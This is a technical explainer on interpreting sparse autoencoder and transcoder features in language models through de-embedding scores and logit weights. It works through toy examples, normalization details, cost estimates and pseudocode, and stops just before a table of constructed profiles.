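# Reading sparse features through token embeddings and output logits

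## What a feature reads and writes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how such networks arrive at their predictions. Since 2023, much of this research has used sparse features as its basic unit. A second, simpler network extracts these features from the model's internal activity, and each feature is inactive on most inputs. A single layer can yield tens of thousands of features, all unlabeled.

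One way to find out what a feature does is to compare its weights with the model's vocabulary. Every feature has one vector that determines when it fires and another that it adds to the model's internal state. Comparing these with the vectors the model uses for words and word fragments gives a list of those that tend to switch the feature on and a list of those the feature makes more likely in the output. Neither list requires running text through the model.

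### From tokens to logits

A model handles text as tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers worked out many of these methods, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, 768 numbers long in the smallest version. At the start of a run, the model looks up each token's vector, and GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position. From then on, each position carries a running vector called the residual stream.

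The layers of the model change this vector by adding to it. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from one position to another: the text determines how much a head takes from each earlier position, while a fixed matrix determines what it copies from there. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, accordingly treat the residual stream as a plain sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For a position that holds token $t$, in a model with $L$ layers,

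$$x = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $\ell$.

At the end the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, then

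$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot x = u_w \cdot e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(u_w \cdot a^{\ell} + u_w \cdot m^{\ell}\right).$$

Everything else depends on that second equality. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each vector that a layer adds to the stream contributes its own term to each logit, and a researcher can compute that term separately. Likewise, when a component partway through the model takes a dot product with the stream, its input is a sum of one term from the token's embedding and one from each earlier layer.

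The equations leave out layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling that varies with the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a design known as tied embeddings, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has two separate matrices. Even so, Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect the unembedding to be the inverse of the embedding. The embedding represents the current token, while the unembedding scores candidates for the next one.

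### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Neurons, the individual entries in the vector between an MLP's two matrices, are poor units to study, although they are the obvious choice. In a small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many of them. The residual stream is at least as crowded. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer model contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

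A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a wide network with one hidden layer, and its training goal is to reconstruct the model's activations at one place while using few hidden units at a time:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and $\sigma$ a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimizes

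$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty pushes most entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. Some later SAEs drop it and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

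Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one sparse feature. Its encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i}$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and its decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Written feature by feature, the equations become

$$z_i = \sigma\left(f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i} \cdot x + b_i\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}.$$

Researchers say that a feature "reads" its input through a dot product with the encoder vector, which sets how strongly the feature fires, and "writes" its decoder vector scaled by that activation. Much earlier work identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue for treating a feature as the pair of encoder and decoder vectors, since either may be interpretable when the other is not.

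A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}\right) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with training loss

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

An SAE describes a state of the model, while a transcoder imitates a step of its computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) proposed transcoders for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind a particular behaviour. With ordinary SAEs, the tracing stalls at every MLP layer because a feature there is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

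Before computing a token list, it helps to check where the sparse network sits, because its location determines which comparisons make sense. SAEs can take their activations from the residual stream, an MLP or attention (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). The encoder and decoder vectors of a residual-stream SAE are in the same space as the token embeddings. So are those of a transcoder, since an MLP takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues works on neuron activations inside the MLP. Its decoder vectors must be multiplied by the MLP's output matrix before they can be compared with the unembedding vectors, and its encoder vectors take dot products with neuron activations, so they can't be compared directly with token embeddings.

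On the writing side, a transcoder feature represents something the MLP adds at that layer, while a residual-stream SAE feature represents part of what the stream already contains, whichever earlier layers put it there. Ablating an SAE feature, which means setting its activation to zero, amounts to subtracting $z_i f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ from the stream.

### How features usually get their labels

Most published feature labels come from a different procedure. A researcher runs the model over a large corpus, records where each feature fires, and collects the passages with the highest activations, often with a few weaker ones for contrast. A person or a second language model then summarizes what the passages have in common, producing an activation-based description. This is a sensible place to start and works well for many features, but it takes a great deal of computing. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and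 colleagues (2025) also note in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that researchers may be unable to find the right passages if the training data are not public.

The label also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a pocket. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. Across four corpora, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

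In BERT, both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of the top-ten lists for random directions in activation space, compared with 80 percent for neurons and 14 percent for sentences drawn at random. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a specific meaning. Training selects sparse features to be more specific than BERT's neurons, so this problem may affect them less, but a label drawn from one corpus still covers only what that corpus contains. A feature that never fires on that corpus gets no label and may be classified as "dead".

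The other weakness would remain even with a perfect corpus. An activation-based description covers when a feature fires but not what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. Its top passages suggest a business feature, but it promotes the concept of war in the output. Both facts are needed to see that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who amplified the feature to get more business talk would get an unexpected result. Liu and Deng attribute the problem to the method itself, because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations that have a function in the model, while the label describes only the contexts in which they appear.

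### Reading the weights instead

The alternative is to skip the corpus and use matrices that training has already fixed. The dot product of a token's embedding with a feature's encoder vector is the token's de-embedding score, and the dot product of the feature's decoder vector with a token's unembedding vector is the token's logit weight. Either set of scores over the whole vocabulary is a token profile, which takes one matrix multiplication to compute. In practice, people look at the top and bottom of the sorted list. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, Liu and Deng report a feature whose highest logit weights fall on "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and other words for cold. They chose it from features that had already passed their tests for coherent lists, so its list is tidier than most.

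The scores take little compute, but their greater advantage is that they are input-invariant. They depend only on the weights, so they are the same whatever text the model is processing. Dunefsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why this is useful. Suppose a researcher wants to know which features before an MLP layer cause a particular feature after it to fire, and an experiment on one sentence points to a feature for Polish surnames. That experiment can't show whether a feature for English surnames would have done the same, or whether there are sentences in which the Polish-surname feature fires and the later feature doesn't. Trying more sentences only enlarges the sample, because the MLP's nonlinearities respond differently to each input.

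With transcoders, the connection between two features is the product of two factors. The earlier feature's activation changes from text to text, but the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector is fixed. A researcher can compute this dot product for every feature in the dictionary, including those for Polish and English surnames, and compare the results without choosing any sentences.

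That deals with the English surnames fairly well, but only partly with the silent cases. When the Polish-surname feature is active, a large fixed weight pushes the later feature towards firing, but other components may outweigh that push in a given sentence. Token profiles have the same strength and limit, with a token's embedding or unembedding vector in place of one of the features.

### Where the method came from

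Reading a model's internal states as vocabulary predates SAEs. The logit lens, from 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, as if the model stopped there. On GPT-2 it produced sensible early guesses that converged on the final prediction, though the intermediate states soon stopped resembling the input tokens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible results on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also warns that a model may represent the same thing differently from layer to layer, which applies equally to a feature's vectors.

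In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the clearest case in which weights alone are enough to describe a computation. In the direct path, a token's embedding travels along the residual stream to the unembedding without passing through any layer, so the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices fully describes the path's effect. The path can capture only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

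Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated an MLP's output as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, and split each vector's effect on a token into a "static score" from the weights and a "dynamic coefficient" from the input. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 top-scoring tokens of sampled vectors. In GPT-2, they linked 37 percent of those tokens to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. Later that year, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to all the model's weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. This included the MLP vectors that determine when a neuron fires, so the approach now covered what a neuron reads as well as what it writes.

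Researchers later applied both the input-side and output-side readings to sparse features. Bricken and colleagues computed logit weights for their SAE features in 2023. For a feature that fires on Arabic script, Arabic tokens formed a small separate cluster in the logit weights, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Their model had a single layer, where a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear, so the logit weights and the ablation result could agree more easily than in a deep model. Dunefsky and colleagues added de-embeddings, the input-side reading, for transcoder features in 2024. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh and colleagues discarded the input-side reading because it scored worse in their labelling pipeline, even on models with tied embeddings. Liu and Deng used it again, and on Llama-3.1-8B it produced coherent token lists in early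 layers where the logit weights produced almost none.

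## Computing which tokens a feature reads

Whether a feature fires at a given position depends mainly on its pre-activation, the number that enters the nonlinear function. With $f$ for the encoder vector, $x$ for the residual stream and $b$ for the bias,

$$p = f \cdot x + b.$$

With ReLU, the feature fires when $p$ is above zero, and its activation is then $p$ itself.

Since the stream is a sum, the pre-activation is a sum too. Suppose the position holds token $t$, and $y_c$ is the vector that an earlier component $c$, an attention head or an MLP, has added there. Then

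$$p = f \cdot e_t + \sum_{c} f \cdot y_c + b.$$

The first term is the token's de-embedding score, and only the $y_c$ terms vary with the surrounding text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* defines the scores for the whole vocabulary as one vector,

$$d = W_E^{\top} f,$$

where $W_E$ holds one token embedding per column. Many code libraries, and Liu and Deng in their formula, hold one token per row instead, in which case the product is $W_E f$. The numbers are the same either way.

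The decomposition applies only to the pre-activation. Dunefsky and colleagues assume the feature is active when they derive it, because ReLU then passes the sum through unchanged. When the feature is inactive, the terms still sum to the pre-activation, but the activation is zero. So the score measures a token's direct contribution to the pre-activation. Whether the feature fires also depends on the bias, on what earlier layers have added, and, in an SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest activations, on the other features' activations.

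### A toy feature

Take a model whose residual stream has three dimensions, and a feature with encoder vector $(2, 1, 0)$ and bias $-1.5$. If the stream contains nothing but the token's embedding, three tokens give these results:

| Token | Embedding | De-embedding score | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kowski" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Smith" | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
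| "cat" | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 | −3.5 | 0 |

Only "kowski" fires the feature. "Smith" has a positive score, but the push is too weak to overcome the bias.

If an attention head adds $(0.5, 0, 0)$ at the position of "Smith", perhaps because a Polish first name came just before, the pre-activation rises by 1 to 0.5 and the feature fires on "Smith". Similarly, a component that adds $(-1, 0, 0)$ at the position of "kowski" lowers the pre-activation by 2 and silences the feature. The de-embedding scores stay at 3 and 1 in both cases.

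### A surname feature in GPT-2

The best-known real example comes from a transcoder that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. For one of its features, the highest-scoring tokens are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They read these as pieces of European surnames, mostly Polish, and concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames.

The list supports a slightly different label. "Polish" is too narrow, because "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one. Elsewhere in the paper, the team associates Eastern European surnames with a first-layer feature that has a very similar list. All five tokens are also fragments that normally end a longer name. The scores directly support the claim that the feature responds to certain surname endings, at the position of the ending. They don't establish that it responds to a Polish surname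 that is a single token, or to one with a different ending. Supporting either claim requires looking up those tokens' scores, which takes seconds.

The example works well partly because the feature reads the stream just before the first MLP, when it contains only the embedding, a position vector and the output of one attention layer. The token's identity therefore still accounts for much of what the feature receives. Other first-layer features in the paper have equally plain token lists, such as variants of the semicolon, years such as 1973 and 1971, or English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. In several experiments, the team tried to interpret a later feature without seeing the text. In most of these, they did not let themselves check which first-layer features were active, because the token lists would have revealed large parts of the prompt. This is strong evidence that de-embeddings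 are useful in the first layer, but it doesn't carry over to deeper layers, where other components have added much more to the stream.

### Layer normalization and learned gains

The toy feature reads the stream as it stands. A residual-stream SAE does the same, and Liu and Deng accordingly write the input-side projection for their SAEs without any normalization. A transcoder reads the stream after the normalization that precedes the MLP. GPT-2's layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's own entries, divides by their standard deviation $s(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. With $\gamma$ for the gains, $\beta$ for the offsets, $\bar{x}$ for the average entry and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the pre-activation becomes

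$$p = f \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}}{s(x)} + \beta\right) + b = \frac{\tilde{f} \cdot x}{s(x)} + \tilde{b},$$

where

$$\tilde{f} = \gamma \odot f - \text{mean}(\gamma \odot f)\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \tilde{b} = b + f \cdot \beta.$$

Folding the normalization into the weights this way moves the gains and the subtraction of the average into the encoder vector, and the offsets into the bias. The appropriate de-embedding score is then $\tilde{f} \cdot e_t$, where $\tilde{f}$ is the resulting encoder vector. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction, so $\tilde{f}$ is $\gamma \odot f$.

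The gains are worth including because they can change the order of the list. With gains of 0.25, 2 and 1 and no subtraction, the toy encoder vector becomes $(0.5, 2, 0)$. "Smith" then scores 2 and "kowski" scores 2.5, whereas without the gains "Smith" scored a third as much as "kowski".

The gains shouldn't always be applied, though. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders on activations taken after layer normalization, but such activations can be taken before or after the gains are applied. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, merges the normalization parameters into the layers that follow, so the normalized vector no longer includes the gains. If a transcoder was trained on such vectors, multiplying its encoder vectors by $\gamma$ would distort the scores. Deciding whether to apply the gains therefore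 requires knowing the exact point in the code where the training activations were taken, not just the layer number.

In Gemma models, normalization multiplies by one plus the stored weight, as the documentation of Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm* specifies, so a stored value of −0.1 means a gain of 0.9. Multiplying by −0.1 instead would reverse the sign of that entry and shrink it to a ninth of its correct size.

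For the remaining division by $s(x)$, Dunefsky and colleagues use a constant, which they estimate by running the model on some text and measuring the vector's length before and after normalization. Without that estimate, the weights can be used to rank tokens, but not to compare a token's score with the bias. A transcoder feature's activation on a token, like the toy feature's 1.5 on "kowski", therefore can't be computed without a value for $s(x)$.

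Liu and Deng computed attention scores for 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B with and without normalizing each feature's decoder vector, and found average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.985. This is mild evidence that ignoring normalization does little harm, but they compared the order of features under a different projection, and the top ten can change even when the correlation over a long ranking is high. For a token list, it is safer to apply the normalization gains at the correct point in the computation, which takes almost no extra work.

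### Scaled embeddings

Some models also multiply the embeddings by a constant before the first layer. NVIDIA documents a module for Gemma models that multiplies the embeddings by the square root of the hidden size, which is the number of entries in the residual stream. Gemma-2B has 2,048 entries, so the factor is about 45.

The factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank. It does matter when comparing a score with the bias or with an earlier layer's contribution. If the toy model had a factor of 45, "Smith" would contribute 45 to the feature, easily enough to overcome the bias of −1.5 and make it fire. Without the factor, the contribution would be calculated as 1, and the feature would wrongly appear to stay inactive.

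Gemma 4 has additional token inputs for each layer besides the main embedding matrix, and these have their own scale factor, according to a change to the model's code on SemanticDiff. De-embedding scores computed from the main matrix leave out whatever a token contributes through these inputs. Readers can check the model's documentation for both complications before computing any scores.

### Dot product or cosine

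A dot product grows with the length of the token's embedding. If the toy vocabulary had a fourth token with embedding $(2, 0, 3)$, its score would be 4, higher than the score for "kowski", even though most of its length is in the third dimension, which the feature doesn't read. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which puts "kowski" (0.95) above the new token (0.50).

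Either order can be right, depending on the feature's input. If the feature reads normalized input and the stream contains only an embedding, normalization gives every embedding the same length, so the cosine predicts the order. Under RMSNorm with gains of 1, "kowski" would contribute about 3.7 and the new token about 1.9. Once other components supply most of the stream's length, the model divides by roughly the same number whichever token is present, so a long embedding keeps its advantage. The dot product is then the better guide, as it always is for an SAE that reads the raw stream. The dot product is a sensible default, with the cosine as an additional check for transcoders in the first layer.

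Cosine lists can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a tool for comparing the features of four Gemma-2B SAEs with the token embeddings. Its author had found, while studying GPT-3's embeddings, that about the same hundred tokens, those closest to the mean embedding, top the cosine list for any vector, in much the same order. The post attributes this to a quirk of high-dimensional geometry. Part of the cause is probably that the embeddings share a common component, so any vector that points even slightly along it will have a fairly high cosine with tokens whose embeddings consist of little else.

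The tool addresses this by dividing each token's cosine distance from the feature vector by its cosine distance from the mean embedding, then ranking tokens by the smallest result. The user can also raise the numerator to a power above 1. For features that fire on a particular word or sequence of letters, the lists contained the expected tokens. The method only partly worked for a feature in layer 10, whose list lacked the number tokens that the author expected. A commenter suggested that this feature fires on a number only when the context makes it likely to be a year.

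Having to choose the power is a weakness, and the post acknowledges that getting relevant lists often took some experimentation with the settings. If someone adjusts the power until the list matches the passages on which the feature fires, the list is no longer independent evidence about the feature. Subtracting the mean embedding from every token before taking cosines is a simpler way to deal with the shared component, and it has no parameter to tune.

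For dot products, subtracting the mean embedding $\mu$ does less than people tend to assume:

$$f \cdot (e_t - \mu) = f \cdot e_t - f \cdot \mu.$$

The second term is the same for every token, so it shifts all scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Layer normalization has a different step that is also called "centring". That step subtracts the average over the entries of one vector, while $\mu$ is the average over all the tokens in the vocabulary.

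### Negative scores and z-scores

Subtracting the mean changes where zero lies, which affects how to interpret negative scores. A negative de-embedding score means that the token's embedding lowers the pre-activation, not that the feature stands for the opposite of the token. A feature with a ReLU has no negative activations that could express an opposite. In the toy example, the feature fires on "cat" only if the rest of the stream contributes more than 3.5.

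Zero is also an arbitrary dividing line because a position always holds some token, so it is more useful to compare tokens with each other. If the average score for a feature is −3, a token at −2 favours the feature more than the average token does. In the toy vocabulary of three tokens, subtracting the average score of 0.67 gives 2.33 for "kowski", 0.33 for "Smith" and −2.67 for "cat".

Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores as well gives z-scores, here about 1.1, 0.2 and −1.3. These rank the tokens within one feature in the same order as the raw scores, but they also help compare features. Encoder vectors differ in length, so a raw score of 3 may be exceptional for one feature and ordinary for another. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) select candidate tokens for transcoder features by z-score, with a cut-off that depends on the model, and then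 run each candidate through the model to see whether the feature activates.

It makes sense to print raw scores alongside z-scores, because only raw scores can be added to the contributions of other components. The average and standard deviation used to compute z-scores give every vocabulary entry the same weight, so a fragment that hardly ever occurs counts as much as "the", and the "average token" is far from the average token in a text.

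### Positions

GPT-2's position vectors add a term $f \cdot q_j$ to the pre-activation at position $j$. Dunefsky and colleagues include the position vector when they trace what activates a feature on a particular text, but their de-embedding uses only the token matrix. Leaving the term out doesn't change how tokens rank, because it acts as a bias that varies with position but is the same for every token at a given position.

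Multiplying the encoder vector by the matrix of position vectors gives a position score for each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. If a few of these scores are much larger than the rest, the feature may respond to position as much as to the token, and the token list alone would not show this. Llama and Gemma models have no position scores because they encode position inside attention and add no position vector to the residual stream.

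### The procedure and its cost

For one feature, the whole calculation fits in a few lines:

```text
inputs:
    f        encoder vector, d entries
    E        token embeddings, V rows of d entries
    gain     gains of the normalization before the MLP
    c        embedding scale factor (1 if the model has none)

if the feature reads normalized input:
    if its training activations included the gains:
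        f = gain * f              # entry by entry
    if the normalization subtracts the average entry:
        f = f - mean(f)

score = c * (E @ f)               # one score per token
z     = (score - mean(score)) / std(score)

sort the tokens by score
print the top 20 and bottom 20 with score and z
```

The toy feature is a convenient test of the code. With $c = 1$ and no normalization, the scores should be 3, 1 and −2. The printout should show leading spaces, since "All" with and without a space before it are two different tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues found separate first-layer features for the two, which would look like duplicates if the printout stripped the spaces.

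Nearly all the computation is the product of `E` and `f`, which takes $V \times d$ multiplications, or 50,257 × 768 ≈ 38.6 million for GPT-2 small. The folding adds at most 768 more, and the scale factor adds one per token. A laptop does all of this in a fraction of a second.

The GPT-2 transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues have 32 features for every dimension of the stream, or 24,576 per layer. Computing all the profiles for one layer takes about 950 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in roughly a second. Memory is the tighter constraint, because a layer's roughly 1.2 billion scores occupy nearly 5 gigabytes at four bytes each. It's therefore better to process the features in batches and keep only the highest and lowest scores for each feature, along with the average and standard deviation. For comparison, Golimblevskaia and colleagues needed about five hours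 on one such processor just to record the activations of Gemma-2-2B's transcoder features over 24 million tokens of text.

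## Computing which tokens a feature promotes

A feature that fires adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Leaving out the final normalization for the moment, write $g$ for the decoder vector, $z$ for the activation and $x_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else in the stream at the end of the model. The logit of token $w$ is then

$$\text{logit}(w) = u_w \cdot (x_{\text{rest}} + z\,g) = u_w \cdot x_{\text{rest}} + z\,(u_w \cdot g).$$

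The factor $u_w \cdot g$ is the token's logit weight. If each row of $W_U$ is one token's unembedding vector, the weights for the whole vocabulary are $W_U\,g$. Some models also add a bias to the logits (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), but the logit weight doesn't include it because the bias is the same whether or not the feature fires.

The full term $z\,(u_w \cdot g)$ is called direct logit attribution, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes as an extension of the logit lens to individual components. It measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction at one position in one text, and it is zero wherever the feature is inactive. A logit weight instead describes what the feature would promote if it fired. Both quantities cover only the direct path, although later layers can also use the feature's output and change the result.

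In the toy model, let the feature's decoder vector be $(0, 1, 2)$:

| Token | Unembedding | Logit weight | Contribution at activation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | (0, 1, 1) | 3 | 4.5 |
| "the" | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The feature has an activation of 1.5 on "kowski" and directly adds 4.5 to the logit for "said". On "Smith" after a Polish first name, its activation is 0.5 and it adds only 1.5. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, adding 4.5 multiplies the odds of "said" against "the" by about 90, while adding 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. A feature's weak activations therefore tend to matter much less than its strong ones.

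A researcher can add up the attributions of transcoder features in different layers, because each layer writes something new to the residual stream. Doing the same with residual-stream SAEs would count much of the stream twice, since most of what it contains at layer 10 may still be there at layer 20.

The algebra also determines which matrices to multiply, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose them by experiment. For Gemma-2-2B, 41 percent of the descriptions based on the decoder and the unembedding passed their test, compared with 37 percent with the embedding matrix. This is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap. Gemma-2 also has tied embeddings, so the gap must come from chance or from other processing. In addition, the test checked whether a description predicts what activates the feature, which a logit weight does not measure.

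### The final normalization

Before the unembedding, the model normalizes the whole stream. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact decomposition for RMSNorm, in which every component's contribution has the same divisor. For a feature, the contribution is

$$\frac{z\,(\gamma \odot u_w) \cdot g}{\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $\gamma$ now holds the gains of the final normalization and $n$ is the number of entries in the stream. In GPT-2, the average entry of $g$ has to come off first, and the divisor is the stream's standard deviation.

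The final normalization's gains are fixed, so they belong in the logit weight. Its divisor depends on the text, and some researchers leave it out. Liu and Deng instead apply the normalization to the decoder vector alone, as do Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which divides the weights by the decoder vector's size. Under RMSNorm, both conventions rank the tokens of a given feature identically. Comparisons between features can differ, because normalizing each decoder vector separately removes any difference in length.

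GPT-2's final normalization includes a learned offset $\beta$, so normalizing a decoder vector alone adds the same score, $u_w \cdot \beta$, to token $w$ in every feature's profile. The model adds this term only once, whichever features fire. Keeping it can push the same tokens towards the top of the lists for many unrelated features, so it is better to drop the offset.

Neither convention reproduces the model's divisor, and the toy feature shows what this can do. Suppose that the stream at "kowski" ends up as the embedding plus the feature's write, $(1, 1, 0) + (0, 1.5, 3) = (1, 2.5, 3)$, and that all gains are 1. The divisor is 2.33, so the 4.5 logits for "said" shrink to 1.93. Removing the feature changes the divisor as well, to 0.82:

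| Token | Logit with the feature | Logit without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | 2.36 | 1.22 | +1.14 |
| "the" | 0.43 | 1.22 | −0.79 |

The feature lowers "the" although its logit weight for "the" is zero. The gap between the two tokens still grows by 1.93, as the attribution predicts, because the rest of the stream contributes equally to both tokens' logits.

For a write that is small compared with the stream, the change in a token's logit is approximately

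$$\Delta\,\text{logit}(w) \approx \frac{z\,(\gamma \odot u_w) \cdot g}{\rho(x)} - \text{logit}(w)\,\frac{z\,(x \cdot g)}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

The second term grows with the token's current logit and with how far the write points along the existing stream. A write that only lengthens the stream changes no logit, whatever its logit weights. *READ* (2026) makes this point about attribution in a video model, where the normalization cancels 32 to 44 percent of the direction read directly from the classifier's weights. By contrast, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the normalization in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 as approximately a simple rescaling, and checks this approximation with a tuned lens.

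The size of the error probably varies a lot between features and texts. Since the second term is the same for two tokens with equal logits, attributions are most reliable for comparing tokens with similar logits. A large attribution to a token with a very high logit is more suspect.

### Adding a constant to every logit

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits:

$$\frac{e^{\text{logit}(w) + c}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}(v) + c}} = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(w)}}{\sum_v e^{\text{logit}(v)}}.$$

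A feature that raised every logit by 10 would not change the prediction. Researchers therefore often centre the logit weights by subtracting their average over the vocabulary, and TransformerLens can apply this centring to the unembedding matrix when it loads a model. On the input side, however, adding the same amount to every token's score can push the feature over its firing threshold.

With only two tokens in the toy vocabulary, centring turns the weights 3 and 0 into 1.5 and −1.5. The weight for "the" becomes negative because the feature makes "the" less likely, even though it leaves that token's logit unchanged. If the two tokens start out equally likely, adding 4.5 to the logit for "said" lowers the probability of "the" from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

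The vocabulary average is a convenient baseline, but it isn't the one that determines which tokens gain probability. For a small change,

$$\Delta \log p(w) \approx z\left(u_w \cdot g - \sum_v p(v)\, u_v \cdot g\right),$$

so a token gains only if its weight exceeds the average over the vocabulary weighted by the model's current probabilities. Suppose "said" already has a probability of 90 percent and "stated" has a logit weight of 1. When the feature fires, "stated" loses probability, even if 1 is far above the average weight in the vocabulary.

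### Decoder length and activation size

Logit weights, like de-embedding scores, aren't directly comparable between features, because with a ReLU, doubling a feature's decoder vector and halving its encoder vector and bias leaves its output unchanged. After this rescaling, the toy feature would have an activation of 0.75 on "kowski" and a logit weight of 6 for "said", and it would still add 4.5 to the logit for "said". Some training methods fix every decoder vector at length 1, so these differences in scale appear only in the activations.

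To compare the strength of two features, it makes sense to multiply each feature's logit weights by its typical activation, such as the median over the positions where it fires. This requires running the model on some text, but storing only one number per feature. When Liu and Deng compared features by ablation, they paired each one with another from the same layer whose decoder length was within 5 percent. Features matched only on decoder length can still differ in their activations, and so in the size of their writes.

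The calculation for one feature is as short as on the input side:

```text
inputs:
    g        decoder vector, d entries
    U        unembedding, V rows of d entries
    gain     gains of the final normalization
             (all 1 if the library has merged them into U)
    a        typical activation, if known

if the final normalization subtracts the average entry:
    g = g - mean(g)
g = gain * g                      # entry by entry

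weight  = U @ g                   # one weight per token
centred = weight - mean(weight)

sort the tokens by centred weight
print the top 20 and bottom 20 with centred and a * centred
print the standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of weight
```

With gains of 1 and no subtraction, the toy feature should give weights of 3 and 0. The last line of the printout describes the whole profile, which a list of twenty tokens can't do.

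### The shapes a profile can take

In many profiles, the weights form a bell curve with a few related tokens far out on one side. Others are lopsided or have two humps. Skewness and kurtosis help distinguish these shapes. Skewness is the average cube of the z-scores and is positive when the longer tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the z-scores, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are heavier.

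Constructed profiles show how the numbers behave. Each row below starts from 50,000 normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1 and then shifts some of them:

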